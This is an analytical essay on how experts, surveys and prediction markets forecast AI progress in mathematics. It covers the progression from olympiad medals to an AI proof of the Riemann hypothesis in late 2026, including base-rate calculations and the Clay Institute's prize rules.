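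One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If solutions arrive at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − e^(−*rt*). This gives 3.9% for a single year and 1 − e^(−0.04 × 1.33), or about 5.2%, for the 16 months from July 2025 to November 2026. Dividing 5.2% equally among the six remaining problems gives about 0.9% for the Riemann hypothesis.

The hypothesis's own history leads to nearly the same estimate. By mid-2025 it had been open for 166 years. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events with little or no track record, something that has not happened in *n* years has an estimated 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next year. For the hypothesis, that is 1/168, or 0.6% a year, and about 0.8% over 16 months.

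The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is right, but a single solved problem is very little evidence about the underlying rate. The 95% interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6, or between 0.1% and 22% a year. The Clay Mathematics Institute also chose problems that had already resisted long effort, so a low rate was to be expected.

More importantly, these rates describe people working without much help from AI, so they are useful for a forecast about AI mainly as a measure of how much has to change. For an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem within 16 months, the rate had to rise to 0.52 a year, 13 times the historical figure. In mid-2025 a forecaster could have doubted that AI would make an entire field 13 times as productive so quickly. Expecting it would have required evidence from AI, since the history of mathematics contained no example of such an increase.

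For ordinary open problems, the same method gives a very different answer. The catalogue of Erdős problems had been recording about five and a half solutions a month, or 88 in 16 months. If AI systems accounted for just one in a hundred of those, the expected number of AI solutions would be 0.88, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.88), or 59%. Even allowing for the older solutions in that count, a forecaster could expect AI to solve some open problem soon after olympiad gold with only modest assumptions about its abilities, far weaker than those needed to expect a solution to the Riemann hypothesis.

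The 2023 survey looks less extreme beside these rates than its dates suggest. Its combined forecasts were very spread out, so a median of 2050 still left some chance of success before the 2040s. For high-level machine intelligence, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A constant-rate curve with the same median gives nearly the same chance by 2027, 11%. If the forecast for famous unsolved problems had a similar shape, its 27-year median implied about an 8% chance by November 2026.

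Based on the historical rate, everyone working on the Millennium Prize Problems together had a 12% chance of solving one over the same three years. AI researchers in 2023 therefore gave an unaided AI a chance not far below that of all mathematicians, though the survey's list of problems was longer, which made solving one more likely. Under the survey's wording, the proof of November 2026 counts only if the AI needed no further human input. The 8% is a rough estimate, but it summarizes the forecast better than "2050" does, and it means that the experts considered the outcome unlikely but not close to impossible.

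Some evidence already suggested that AI was unusually hard to forecast. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which users did much better than Laplace's rule. Their advantage was 1.25 points across all questions but 0.88 on the 56 about AI. He points out that the AI questions may simply have been harder.

### Chess, Go and human careers

Games offered precedents for how quickly a machine moves from good to exceptional. In chess, it took 30 years from the first time a program beat a person in a tournament game, in 1967, to the defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In Go, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. The starting points were different, since the chess program's opponent was an amateur and the European Go champion was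 a professional. But a forecaster using these precedents could have justified anything from a few months to a few decades.

Both precedents may also not apply to open problems. Champions and amateurs play the same game under the same rules, so a program that keeps improving will eventually pass them all. Olympiad problems and open problems both require a proof, but an olympiad contestant knows that a short one exists. Programs can also practice games endlessly and get a clear result each time. In their 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with about 50,000 in Lee Sedol's life. Mathematics has no opponent to play against, but proof checkers such as Lean do provide a clear result, so in that respect the comparison with games was stronger than it looked.

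IMO contestants who become mathematicians usually take most of a decade to prove a publishable theorem, because they first need an undergraduate degree and much of a doctorate. Terence Tao, who was exceptionally young at both stages, won IMO gold in 1988 and received his doctorate in 1996. The survey gaps of 10 to 15 years are of the same order. Respondents may have had human careers in mind, although Grace's team did not ask for their reasons.

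A person spends much of that time learning what others have already proved. A language model can skip those years of reading because it learns from a large part of the mathematical literature during training, before it attempts any olympiad problem. The comparison is more relevant to the part of a doctorate spent trying ideas, failing and working out what to try next. When Epoch AI asked mathematicians about the future of their field, one of the main uncertainties was whether AI could quickly learn to do this.

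### What mathematicians told Epoch AI

Epoch AI interviewed the olympiad expert Evan Chen and three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics: Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds. It published the results after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. All four thought that AI could in principle automate mathematical research, but they disagreed about how soon this would happen and how long people would remain useful.

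Borcherds gave the most definite date. He said AI would not overtake people at research in the next year and almost certainly would within 100 years, "so I'll go for about ten years or so." He expected a short phase in which people and AI produced proofs together, after which human intervention would only make the results worse. He also gave little weight to claims that AI would never truly understand mathematics. Strong chess players had once told him that computers would soon stop improving for the same reason, but the computers kept improving. This comparison is more cautious than a forecast based on chess's 30-year timetable, because it concerns only whether a limit exists.

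Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. He thought mathematicians would first need "a lot of experience with the hybrid model", in which people and AI work together. He accepted that full automation might be possible within a decade, given investment on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

His doubts rested on how AI learns. He said that models could suggest plausible strategies for a hard problem but were very bad at learning from a failed attempt. This was partly because of the training material, since mathematicians "only publish our best proofs of our best theorems". A graduate student tries bad ideas and hears from an expert why they are bad, but almost none of this is published. Tao and Chen also pointed out that a specialised area has little literature, which Tao put at perhaps a dozen relevant papers.

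If these were the real obstacles, the length of the interval depended on whether developers could find another source of experience. The mathematicians suggested recording how people correct an AI's mistakes, or using formal proof checkers to generate large amounts of training data. Epoch AI suggested a third method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many chains of reasoning and training strengthens those that work. OpenAI had already trained o1 this way. This gives a model practice at noticing and fixing its own errors, which is close to the experience Tao thought was missing. Epoch AI left open whether any of these methods would be enough.

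AI advanced faster than some of the nearer-term expectations. Tao thought that within around five years a mathematician might explain a proof to an AI and get help writing the formal version. About two years later, AI had produced the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Borcherds was closer when he said that AI was already nearly able to formalise a great deal of human mathematics.

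The longer-term forecasts are harder to score because Borcherds's ten years run to about 2034 and Tao's three to four years to about 2028. Both men were also describing something broader than the events of 2025 and 2026. Tao's hybrid phase is consistent with an AI settling a famous conjecture under a mathematician's guidance while people still choose most of the problems and decide which results matter. Neither Epoch AI's article nor the surveys include a forecast of when AI would first solve an open problem.

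## July 2024 to July 2025: olympiad medals and earlier machine discoveries

Before AI won any olympiad medal, it had already improved on the best known answers to some open questions. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system that searched for large "cap sets". In the card game Set, for example, each of the 81 cards is a point in a four-dimensional grid, three matching cards form a line, and a cap set is a group of cards that contains no line. The largest possible cap set in the game has 20 cards. Nobody knows the largest size in eight dimensions, where the record was 496 points until FunSearch found a cap set of 512.

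### How program search works

In FunSearch, a language model wrote a short program that ranked every point in the grid, and a fixed procedure then went down the ranking, adding each point unless it completed a line. The size of the finished set was the program's score. FunSearch saved the best programs and gave them to the model as examples for its next attempt. Most attempts were useless, but a computer could score each one quickly and discard the failures.

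AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, used a similar loop to improve whole programs. One of its results is an arrangement of 593 non-overlapping spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592.

Results like these are easier to check than a proof, but they don't show that no better example exists. A computer can confirm that FunSearch's 512 points contain no line, which proves that the largest cap set in eight dimensions has at least 512 points. Proving that 512 is the maximum would require showing that every set of 513 points contains a line. There are far too many sets to test, so this takes a general argument, which a search for better examples cannot produce.

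Program search also needs a score that can improve gradually. A cap set of 500 points is better than one of 490, so the program that produced it is worth keeping and modifying. Attempted proofs rarely have such a score, because a proof with one false step may be nearly right or worthless. Epoch AI made a similar distinction before the 2025 olympiad. It considered AlphaEvolve's advances impressive, but they all came from numerical optimisation, which it thought was different from writing proofs that rely on abstraction and creativity.

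If FunSearch's better construction counts as a result on an open problem, AI produced such a result about 19 months before it reached olympiad gold. This does not contradict the order that surveyed AI researchers expected, because the survey questions were about proving theorems.

### The silver medal of July 2024

The Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level in 2024 proved theorems. Its main component, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, so a computer could check millions of practice attempts without human help.

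*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof treats a proof much like a board game. The position is the known facts and the remaining goals. A move is a "tactic", a short Lean command that changes the goals. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how many more the proof needs, and a search program follows the most promising moves. AlphaProof loses a point for every move, which favours short proofs. If a move splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof must prove them all.

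The network first learned from a large collection of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. People had written far too few Lean problems for it to practice on next, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Even an inaccurate translation was useful, because it was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Lean checked each attempt, and training on the outcomes improved the network's suggestions. This stage used as much computing as 4,000 of Google's AI chips provide in 20 days.

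For the 2024 contest, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of them. AlphaProof then trained on variations of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, to help it prove the original. It solved three of the five this way, each in two to three days.

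This extra practice improved AlphaProof's results substantially but required far more computing. On past IMO problems other than geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of one chip's time per problem. With 360,000 times as much computing, or 500 days of chip time per problem, it solved 58%. Most of that time was spent on variations. Even then, it solved only about a fifth of the combinatorics problems, compared with almost three quarters of those in algebra and number theory.

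A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. It uses a language model to suggest extra points to add to a diagram, and a program to work out what follows from them. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds after receiving the problem in its own formal language, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

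The four solutions earned 28 points, one short of gold. Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. In three of the ten contests before 2025, 28 points would have been enough for gold. Even a gold medal would not have won Yudkowsky his bet with Christiano, because the bet required the AI to keep to the contest's time limits.

AlphaProof solved three problems, including the sixth, which only five contestants solved. Timothy Gowers, who helped mark the solutions, called one non-obvious construction "well beyond what I thought was state of the art." Epoch AI was less impressed by the proof of problem 6. People establish general facts about the function in the problem, whereas AlphaProof applied the given condition repeatedly in a long analysis of cases. None of the seven solutions in the official marking guide resembled AlphaProof's. Epoch AI suspected that this kind of repetitive case analysis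 would fail on most interesting mathematics.

Hubert and colleagues identified another obstacle to research. Olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of concepts, while research mathematicians also have to invent new ones. Yet many open problems, including some of Erdős's, can be stated with existing concepts, and nobody could predict which of them would need new ones to solve.

### Why forecasts fell before the contest

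The silver medal raised expectations sharply. On Manifold, the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows a 20-point jump beside a premature news report and a 30-point jump beside the official announcement. Christiano wrote there that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought an AI might manage geometry and certain kinds of algebra and number theory, which matched the 2024 result well. He estimated that those abilities alone would win gold in 10–20% of years.

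Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, concerned only the 2025 contest. It required the AI to meet the human time limits but allowed closed-source systems and formal proofs. Its price was 77% at one point after the silver medal, had fallen to 52% by the spring of 2025, and was 44% in the last weeks before the contest. Since an AI did reach gold, these forecasts became less accurate as the contest approached, with Brier scores of 0.05, 0.23 and 0.31.

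Traders had reasons for their growing doubt. Leading language models had scored below 5% on the 2025 USAMO, the American olympiad, which also requires full proofs. Traders suspected that the models had learned to take shortcuts, because training had mostly rewarded correct final answers. A newer Gemini model scored about 25% a few weeks later, but one trader distrusted the result because the problems were already public by then. Another trader bet against gold after hearing Terence Tao on a podcast, thinking that Tao might have inside information. Google DeepMind had also published little about AlphaProof since the silver medal.

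The prices were not entirely consistent. Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* listed related markets that put gold at the 2025 contest at 45% and gold at any contest by the end of 2025 at 58%. After July 2024 only one contest remained before that deadline, so the 13-point gap came from differences in the rules or careless trading.

Rules mattered even more on Polymarket, where people bet real money. Its question would resolve to "yes" only if either of two AI olympiad competitions confirmed a win, according to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. Late trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar even though two companies had already announced gold-level scores, so the price was a very poor guide to whether AI would reach gold level.

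The last public evidence before the announcements was also discouraging. *MathArena* (2025) describes a project that tests language models on new contests as soon as the problems appear, before they can enter any model's training data. Gadgil's *AI for Mathematics* (2025) reports that after the 2025 IMO the project tested the models that were already public and gave the verdict "Not Even Bronze". Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 31%, which is about 13 of the 42 points and below the 19 required for bronze.

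OpenAI announced its gold-level score within about a day of that verdict. MathArena's results were accurate for the models it could test, but the companies had stronger unreleased models. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the techniques were so recent that the result surprised even many of the company's researchers. Outside forecasters relying on published scores could not have known about these techniques, but they could have allowed for the possibility of an unreleased model.

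### The gold medals of July 2025

OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google DeepMind followed on 21 July. Both systems solved the first five problems completely and failed on the sixth, scoring 35 points, which was the gold cutoff. They read the official problems without needing people to translate them into Lean, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

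Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which follows several lines of reasoning at once and combines them before answering. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that its developers trained it further with reinforcement learning on theorem proving and multi-step reasoning, and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on approaching the IMO.

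OpenAI disclosed less. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a statement by Alexander Wei, who led the work, describing an experimental language model that used no tools or internet access. Wei attributed the advance to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to giving the model more computing time to reason. A colleague said the team had done very little IMO-specific work. Earlier training had mostly rewarded answers that a computer could check. Wei said the new approach went beyond such clear-cut rewards but did not explain how.

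In 2021, Wei was a doctoral student of Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the early forecasting contest. Wei predicted then that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be 30% by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. The best score had passed 90% by the start of 2025.

Since Lean had not checked these proofs, people had to mark them. IMO coordinators marked Google DeepMind's as they would a student's, and found most of them easy to follow. OpenAI, which did not take part in that process, had three former IMO medallists mark each of its solutions. Its proofs were terse and ungrammatical, but OpenAI published them, so mathematicians could look for errors.

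Tao warned against comparing such results with one another or with the scores of human contestants. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, rewrites the questions, lets the students work together, submits only their best solutions, or quietly withdraws the team if it does badly. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could win gold with some of these changes. His warning applies most strongly to comparisons between the companies, since neither company had published its full method in advance. It gives less reason to doubt that the systems could solve the problems, because their complete proofs were public.

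### How much the medals revealed

In August, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals were little evidence of how far AI had advanced, because of bad luck with the problems. It relied on olympiad expert Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, which run from 5 for the easiest IMO problems to 50 for those he calls brutal.

| 2025 problem | Subject | Rating | What the two systems did |
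|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Replaced a simple visual step with long algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through the calculations |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Followed the obvious approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Followed the obvious approach |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Followed the obvious approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Did not find the answer |

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the contest's first five. Google announced in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem 6 rated 40. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. This one had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

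The sixth problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. An obvious arrangement needs 4,048 tiles, and the best needs 2,112. A program search like AlphaEvolve's might find the better arrangement, but a contestant must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. The language models did not even find the minimum number.

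Public models were also closer to gold than their scores suggested. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of its four attempts at MathArena, and came fairly close on problems 4 and 5. For each attempt it wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, which reportedly raised its score a good deal. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, then claimed to have reached gold level with the same model, using a more elaborate prompting procedure and no extra training. He did this after the contest, so it is weaker evidence than a result under contest conditions.

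Epoch AI did see one real achievement, the systems' reliability. Each system submitted a single solution per problem, and all five solutions had no logical gaps, although no program had verified them. Reliability matters more in research than Epoch AI's emphasis on difficulty suggests. A long proof fails if any step is wrong, so a model that makes fewer errors per step can attempt much longer arguments even if its ideas are no more original.

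Greg Burnham, who wrote the analysis for Epoch AI, had published his own forecasts before the contest. He gave a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a qualitatively creative solution to any problem. Two models then solved problem 3. That problem is usually hard, but it was unusually easy in 2025. A reader in the discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* used past contests to estimate the chance of a problem 3 that easy at 8%. Most of Burnham's error therefore came from the choice of problems, though he also admitted he had not expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

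People who found the medals important cared most about that improvement. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* argues that the medal was surprising but not a very big deal, and that winning it with a general-purpose model was a big deal. Brown contrasted the model with game-playing systems, which researchers had spent years building to master one narrow skill. Researchers would have to rebuild a specialised prover for other work, but a general model that learns to write sound proofs can also read the literature and discuss a problem in a mathematician's own terms.

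Many forecasts had not made this distinction. The Manifold price of 44% covered gold by any kind of AI, including an improved AlphaProof. Burnham had given that system a 70% chance of gold if Google released its results. Traders must therefore have given a language model without formal tools less than a 44% chance. The company Harmonic also solved the same five problems, using a system that wrote formal proofs.

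Sceptics replied that the model's generality was unproven. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that it had scored only slightly more than Google DeepMind's system of the year before, and that nobody outside OpenAI had seen direct evidence of its wider abilities. A LessWrong reader suspected that the training had depended on the fact that a computer can in principle check any mathematical proof, and might not work in other fields. This is a serious reason to doubt that law or management will see the same progress, but it gives little reason to doubt progress on open problems, because a computer can check research proofs in the same way.

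### Olympiad problems and months of research

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, was impressed by the gold medals but wary of reading too much into them. Quoted in Willison (2025), he asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis was now clearly on the horizon, and answered, "Obviously not." He wrote that IMO contestants have an average of 1.5 hours for each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. One of his recent papers solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017.

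A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, more than 1,300 times as long as a contestant has for one problem. Litt did not claim to know what would stop AI from handling work of that length, but he listed likely obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. He accepted that some or all of these might be solved soon, or might already have been, and thought it pretty likely that many or all would be solved within his career. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* responded that AI had just moved from ten-minute problems to hundred-minute ones, and asked why the growth should stop there.

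An AI wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 16 months after Litt's remarks. He had given no probability or date, so his remarks cannot be given a Brier score. The proof does not make his caution unreasonable, because five problems of easy to medium difficulty could not have shown that such a proof was near, and the historical rate of progress on the hypothesis implied about a 1% chance of a proof over those 16 months. His remarks were less useful as a guide to ordinary open problems, some of which take an expert days rather than years.

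Sheryl Hsu, who worked on OpenAI's model, wrote that she would not be surprised if models were deriving new theorems and contributing to original research by the next year. A LessWrong reader considered this "pretty unlikely but not laughably incredible". Three months later, Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to prove that Nesterov's method always converges to the right value.

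## August 2025 to mid-2026: forecasts made after the gold medals

A month after AI systems won olympiad gold, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help solve one. The institute had launched this large panel in June 2025 to collect monthly forecasts about AI. Members answered between 18 August and 15 September, before Ryu's proof in October.

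### The LEAP forecasts

According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A few mathematicians commented, but they were not one of the panel's groups. The experts' probabilities come from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

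| By the end of | Lowest quarter of experts gave at most | Median expert | Highest quarter gave at least | Highest tenth gave at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% | 44.5% |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% | 95% |

Superforecasters and the public gave much the same answers as the experts, although on most LEAP questions the experts expected faster progress than the public did. All three groups had read the same background note, which mentioned that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems.

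The medians of 10% for 2027 and 20% for 2030 are close to what that record alone implies. At the historical rate of 0.04 solutions a year, the chance that anyone would solve a Millennium Prize Problem was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The median was clearly higher than the historical rate implies only for 2040, when that rate gives 46%. The match for the earlier dates may be a coincidence, but a forecaster could have reached the same figures by assuming that mathematicians would keep their old pace and that AI would contribute to whatever they solved.

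Most of the experts spent little time on the question. Over LEAP's first three surveys, the median expert took 44 minutes for each set of five or six questions, not counting time spent off the page looking things up. The median superforecaster took 90 minutes.

The median probabilities in LEAP pass 50% in about 2037. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem was the year 2050. Part of the difference comes from how the questions were worded, since the earlier one allowed no further human input and LEAP's counted a solution by people with enough help from AI.

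Leaders of AI companies expected much faster progress. In March 2025, Anthropic had told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including mathematics, by 2027. Murphy and colleagues thought this could imply a much earlier date for solving a Millennium Prize Problem, but could not say how much earlier. Anthropic had given no probability for its forecast and no criteria for judging whether it had come true.

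### Why forecasters disagreed

LEAP asked people to explain their forecasts. Many cited FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard, unpublished problems with known answers. Its hardest level is Tier 4. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving a Millennium Prize Problem and might do so within 18 months.

| Subject | Reasons for a high forecast | Reasons for a low forecast |
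|---|---|---|
| Contests and benchmarks | Olympiad gold and rising FrontierMath scores showed rapid progress that would probably continue | Olympiad problems need only known techniques and an afternoon, and AI solved less than 10% of Tier 4 |
| Company statements | Hassabis's remark was strong, concrete evidence | Companies have an interest in optimism, and the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute had said AI was very far from contributing |
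| Base rates | AI makes the historical record a poor guide | Mathematicians had solved one of seven problems in 25 years |
| Type of problem | Proofs can be checked, and some of the problems suit numerical exploration | A solution needs new concepts, not just new uses of old ones |
| Design of AI systems | Better language models would be enough, with proof checkers and human partners | Language models recombine patterns they have learned, so a new design is necessary |
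| "Substantially assist" | Any real acceleration of human work counts | Only help that people could not have done without counts |

The two sides mostly agreed on what AI had done so far. One mathematician on the panel accepted that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but thought those results would be very easy for the best mathematicians. That was a fair description of the evidence in September 2025, but it is a weaker argument about 2040 because it concerns the models of the time and the forecast covered 15 more years of development.

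More relevant evidence than olympiad gold was also available. One expert had become much more optimistic because Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had announced, in August 2025, what the expert took to be the first confirmed case of a language model producing new mathematics.

Those who doubted the design of language models had more specific arguments. One pointed out that reinforcement learning needs problems with a way to reward success, and thought nobody had managed this for mathematics beyond the level of human experts. But training can reward any proof that Lean verifies, as AlphaProof's did, whether or not a person has found it before. The model gets no reward until it succeeds, though, so it learns almost nothing from problems far beyond its ability and needs a supply of problems just within reach.

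Another expert thought that if language models could not produce the necessary insights, researchers who had built their careers on these models would take years to accept this and try something else. A third saw little commercial reason to build an AI that could solve such problems, which are much harder than most work that companies pay for. But a company might gain this ability as a by-product of training models to reason well in general, which is how OpenAI described its olympiad result.

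Some forecasters compared the problems with the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it by reducing it to a long list of cases and having a computer check them. One expert thought the Riemann hypothesis might suit a similar partnership. The comparison supports AI assistance more than an autonomous solution, and LEAP's question covered both.

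Hassabis's statement deserved more weight than forecasters with low estimates gave it. Companies have reasons to exaggerate, but they also know about unpublished work, as the olympiad results had just shown. Still, Hassabis had given no details that an outsider could check, and it is hard to judge how close a proof is until the last step works.

### When a problem counts as solved

Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities also had a reason unrelated to AI. LEAP's question would resolve "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reported by the deadline that a solution had been found, either by AI or by people who said AI had helped them substantially. A panel of five specialists would decide whether the help was substantial by voting on whether the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

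The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* sets three conditions before the institute will consider a solution. The solution must have appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years must have passed since then, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it.

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), a solution should normally appear in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and a process for having specialists verify the paper. The institute can relax these requirements if experts advise that a published solution is probably correct. The two-year wait begins with that publication, not with an announcement or a draft posted online. To judge general acceptance, the institute may consider how many independent papers, conferences and awards have dealt with the solution.

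If a solution meets all three conditions, the institute decides whether to examine it in detail. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts on the problem, and makes its decision after they report. The rules set no deadline for the committee. They allow the prize to go to one person or several and do not mention AI.

For a solution to complete this process by the end of 2027, a journal had to publish it by the end of 2025, less than four months after LEAP's survey closed. Referees can easily take longer than that over an important proof, so in practice someone would have needed a nearly finished solution at the time of the survey. The 2030 deadline required publication by the end of 2028, and even that left no time for the committee. In the only precedent, more than seven years passed between Perelman's first paper on the Poincaré conjecture and the award.

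LEAP's criteria did not mention the prize, however. On a looser reading, it would be enough for the institute to state publicly that someone had solved a problem, which it can do at any time. It has since commented on solutions long before any prize was possible. 科学なるほど新聞's *ミレニアム懸賞問題（1問100万ドルがかかった、数学の7つの難問）とは？* (2026), a Japanese guide to the problems, reports that after an announcement in September 2026, the institute described the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as apparently settled. The institute's list then showed the problem as "Active" instead of "Unsolved".

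The Clay Mathematics Institute responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 4 December 2026, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the institute called the proof historic but said that checking it by computer did not satisfy the prize rules. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance.

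A proof announced in November 2026 cannot complete a two-year wait before November 2028. On the strict reading, the question about LEAP's first deadline must therefore resolve as "no", even though AI helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem more than a year before that deadline. On the looser reading, it could resolve as "yes" if the institute's statements count as reports of a solution and the five specialists agree about the AI's role.

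### A superforecaster's 2%, 40% and 80%

In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed Dan Mayland, a panel member and superforecaster who also worked on LEAP. Mayland explained how he dealt with the rules and gave probabilities of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 figure was far below the experts' median of 10%, and his 2030 figure was twice their median of 20%.

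Mayland first went through the question for details that might decide it, and found the two-year wait. He called this discovery "super satisfying" because it let him put the 2027 forecast almost at zero, whatever he thought of AI. A "yes" by 2027 requires both that AI solve a problem by then and that the institute confirm the solution in time, and he thought the chance of timely confirmation was negligible.

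If he applied the rule consistently, his forecast of 40% by 2030 meant at least a 40% chance that a journal would publish an AI-assisted solution by the end of 2028. Assuming a constant rate from September 2025, that implies about a 30% chance of publication by the end of 2027. Someone could therefore believe that AI had a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 and correctly answer 2% to the first question, but a reader who saw only the 2% would think that person was a sceptic.

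For the later dates, Mayland relied most on Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Since nobody can know everything, he described his task as deciding whether Hassabis was a serious person. He also thought very powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040. He gave less weight to benchmarks, though he considered FrontierMath's Tier 4 somewhat closer to the Millennium Prize Problems than the olympiad was.

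He rejected a base rate of one solution in 25 years because the problems are much older than the prize. He estimated their average age at about 100 years, which would make solutions much rarer. Counting all of those years probably makes the rate too low. The institute chose problems that were still unsolved in 2000, so the years before then could not have contained a solution, though they do show that the problems are hard.

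Finally, Mayland did a pre-mortem, imagining that his forecast had turned out wrong and asking why. He might have erred by assuming that problems hard for people must be hard for AI, or in the opposite direction by believing too much of the publicity about AI. He thought the first mistake was more likely, because the systems Google DeepMind was already using would not get worse.

Reynolds told Mayland that experts and superforecasters had both given about 20% for 2030. Mayland suggested that some had never seen Hassabis's statement and others had been put off by the prize rules. He warned that a loosely written question can leave 100 people forecasting 100 different questions. LEAP's medians have the same problem, because a 10% forecast for 2027 could come from someone who expected little of AI and ignored the rules, or from someone who expected a great deal and thought the institute might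 make an early announcement.

### Prediction markets

Forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold cover a longer period, but far fewer people made them. The main Metaculus question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), also required publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but not a two-year wait.

The most popular of the Manifold markets was Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which required a formally accepted proof. Two others shared the title *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* but the second of them had no option after 2050. Later readings come from Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* and Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?*

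| Date | Site and event | Forecast | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Metaculus, independent AI solution | Median December 2033, 39% before 2030 | 14 |
| July 2025 | Manifold, before 2030 | 31% | 173 |
| July 2025 | Manifold, by year, options to 2099 | 55% in 2025–2029 | 46 |
| July 2025 | Manifold, by year, options to 2050 | 31% in 2025–2029, 33% in 2030–2034 | 53 |
| August 2025 | Metaculus, independent AI solution | Median August 2035, 27% before 2030 | 18 |
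| October 2025 | Manifold, before 2050 | 84% | 41 |
| February 2026 | Manifold, before 2035 | 50% | 101 |
| June 2026 | Metaculus, independent AI solution | Median December 2035, 26.5% before 2030 | 17 |

The Manifold prices of 31% and 55% were for almost the same event in the same month. A trader could have bought "yes" at 31 in one market and "no" at 45 in the other, paying 76 in total and receiving 100 if both markets resolved the same way. Nobody had closed the gap, but the profit was in play money and came to only about 6% a year if the trader had to wait until 2030. A 24-point difference between such markets is therefore weak evidence that traders had learned something new.

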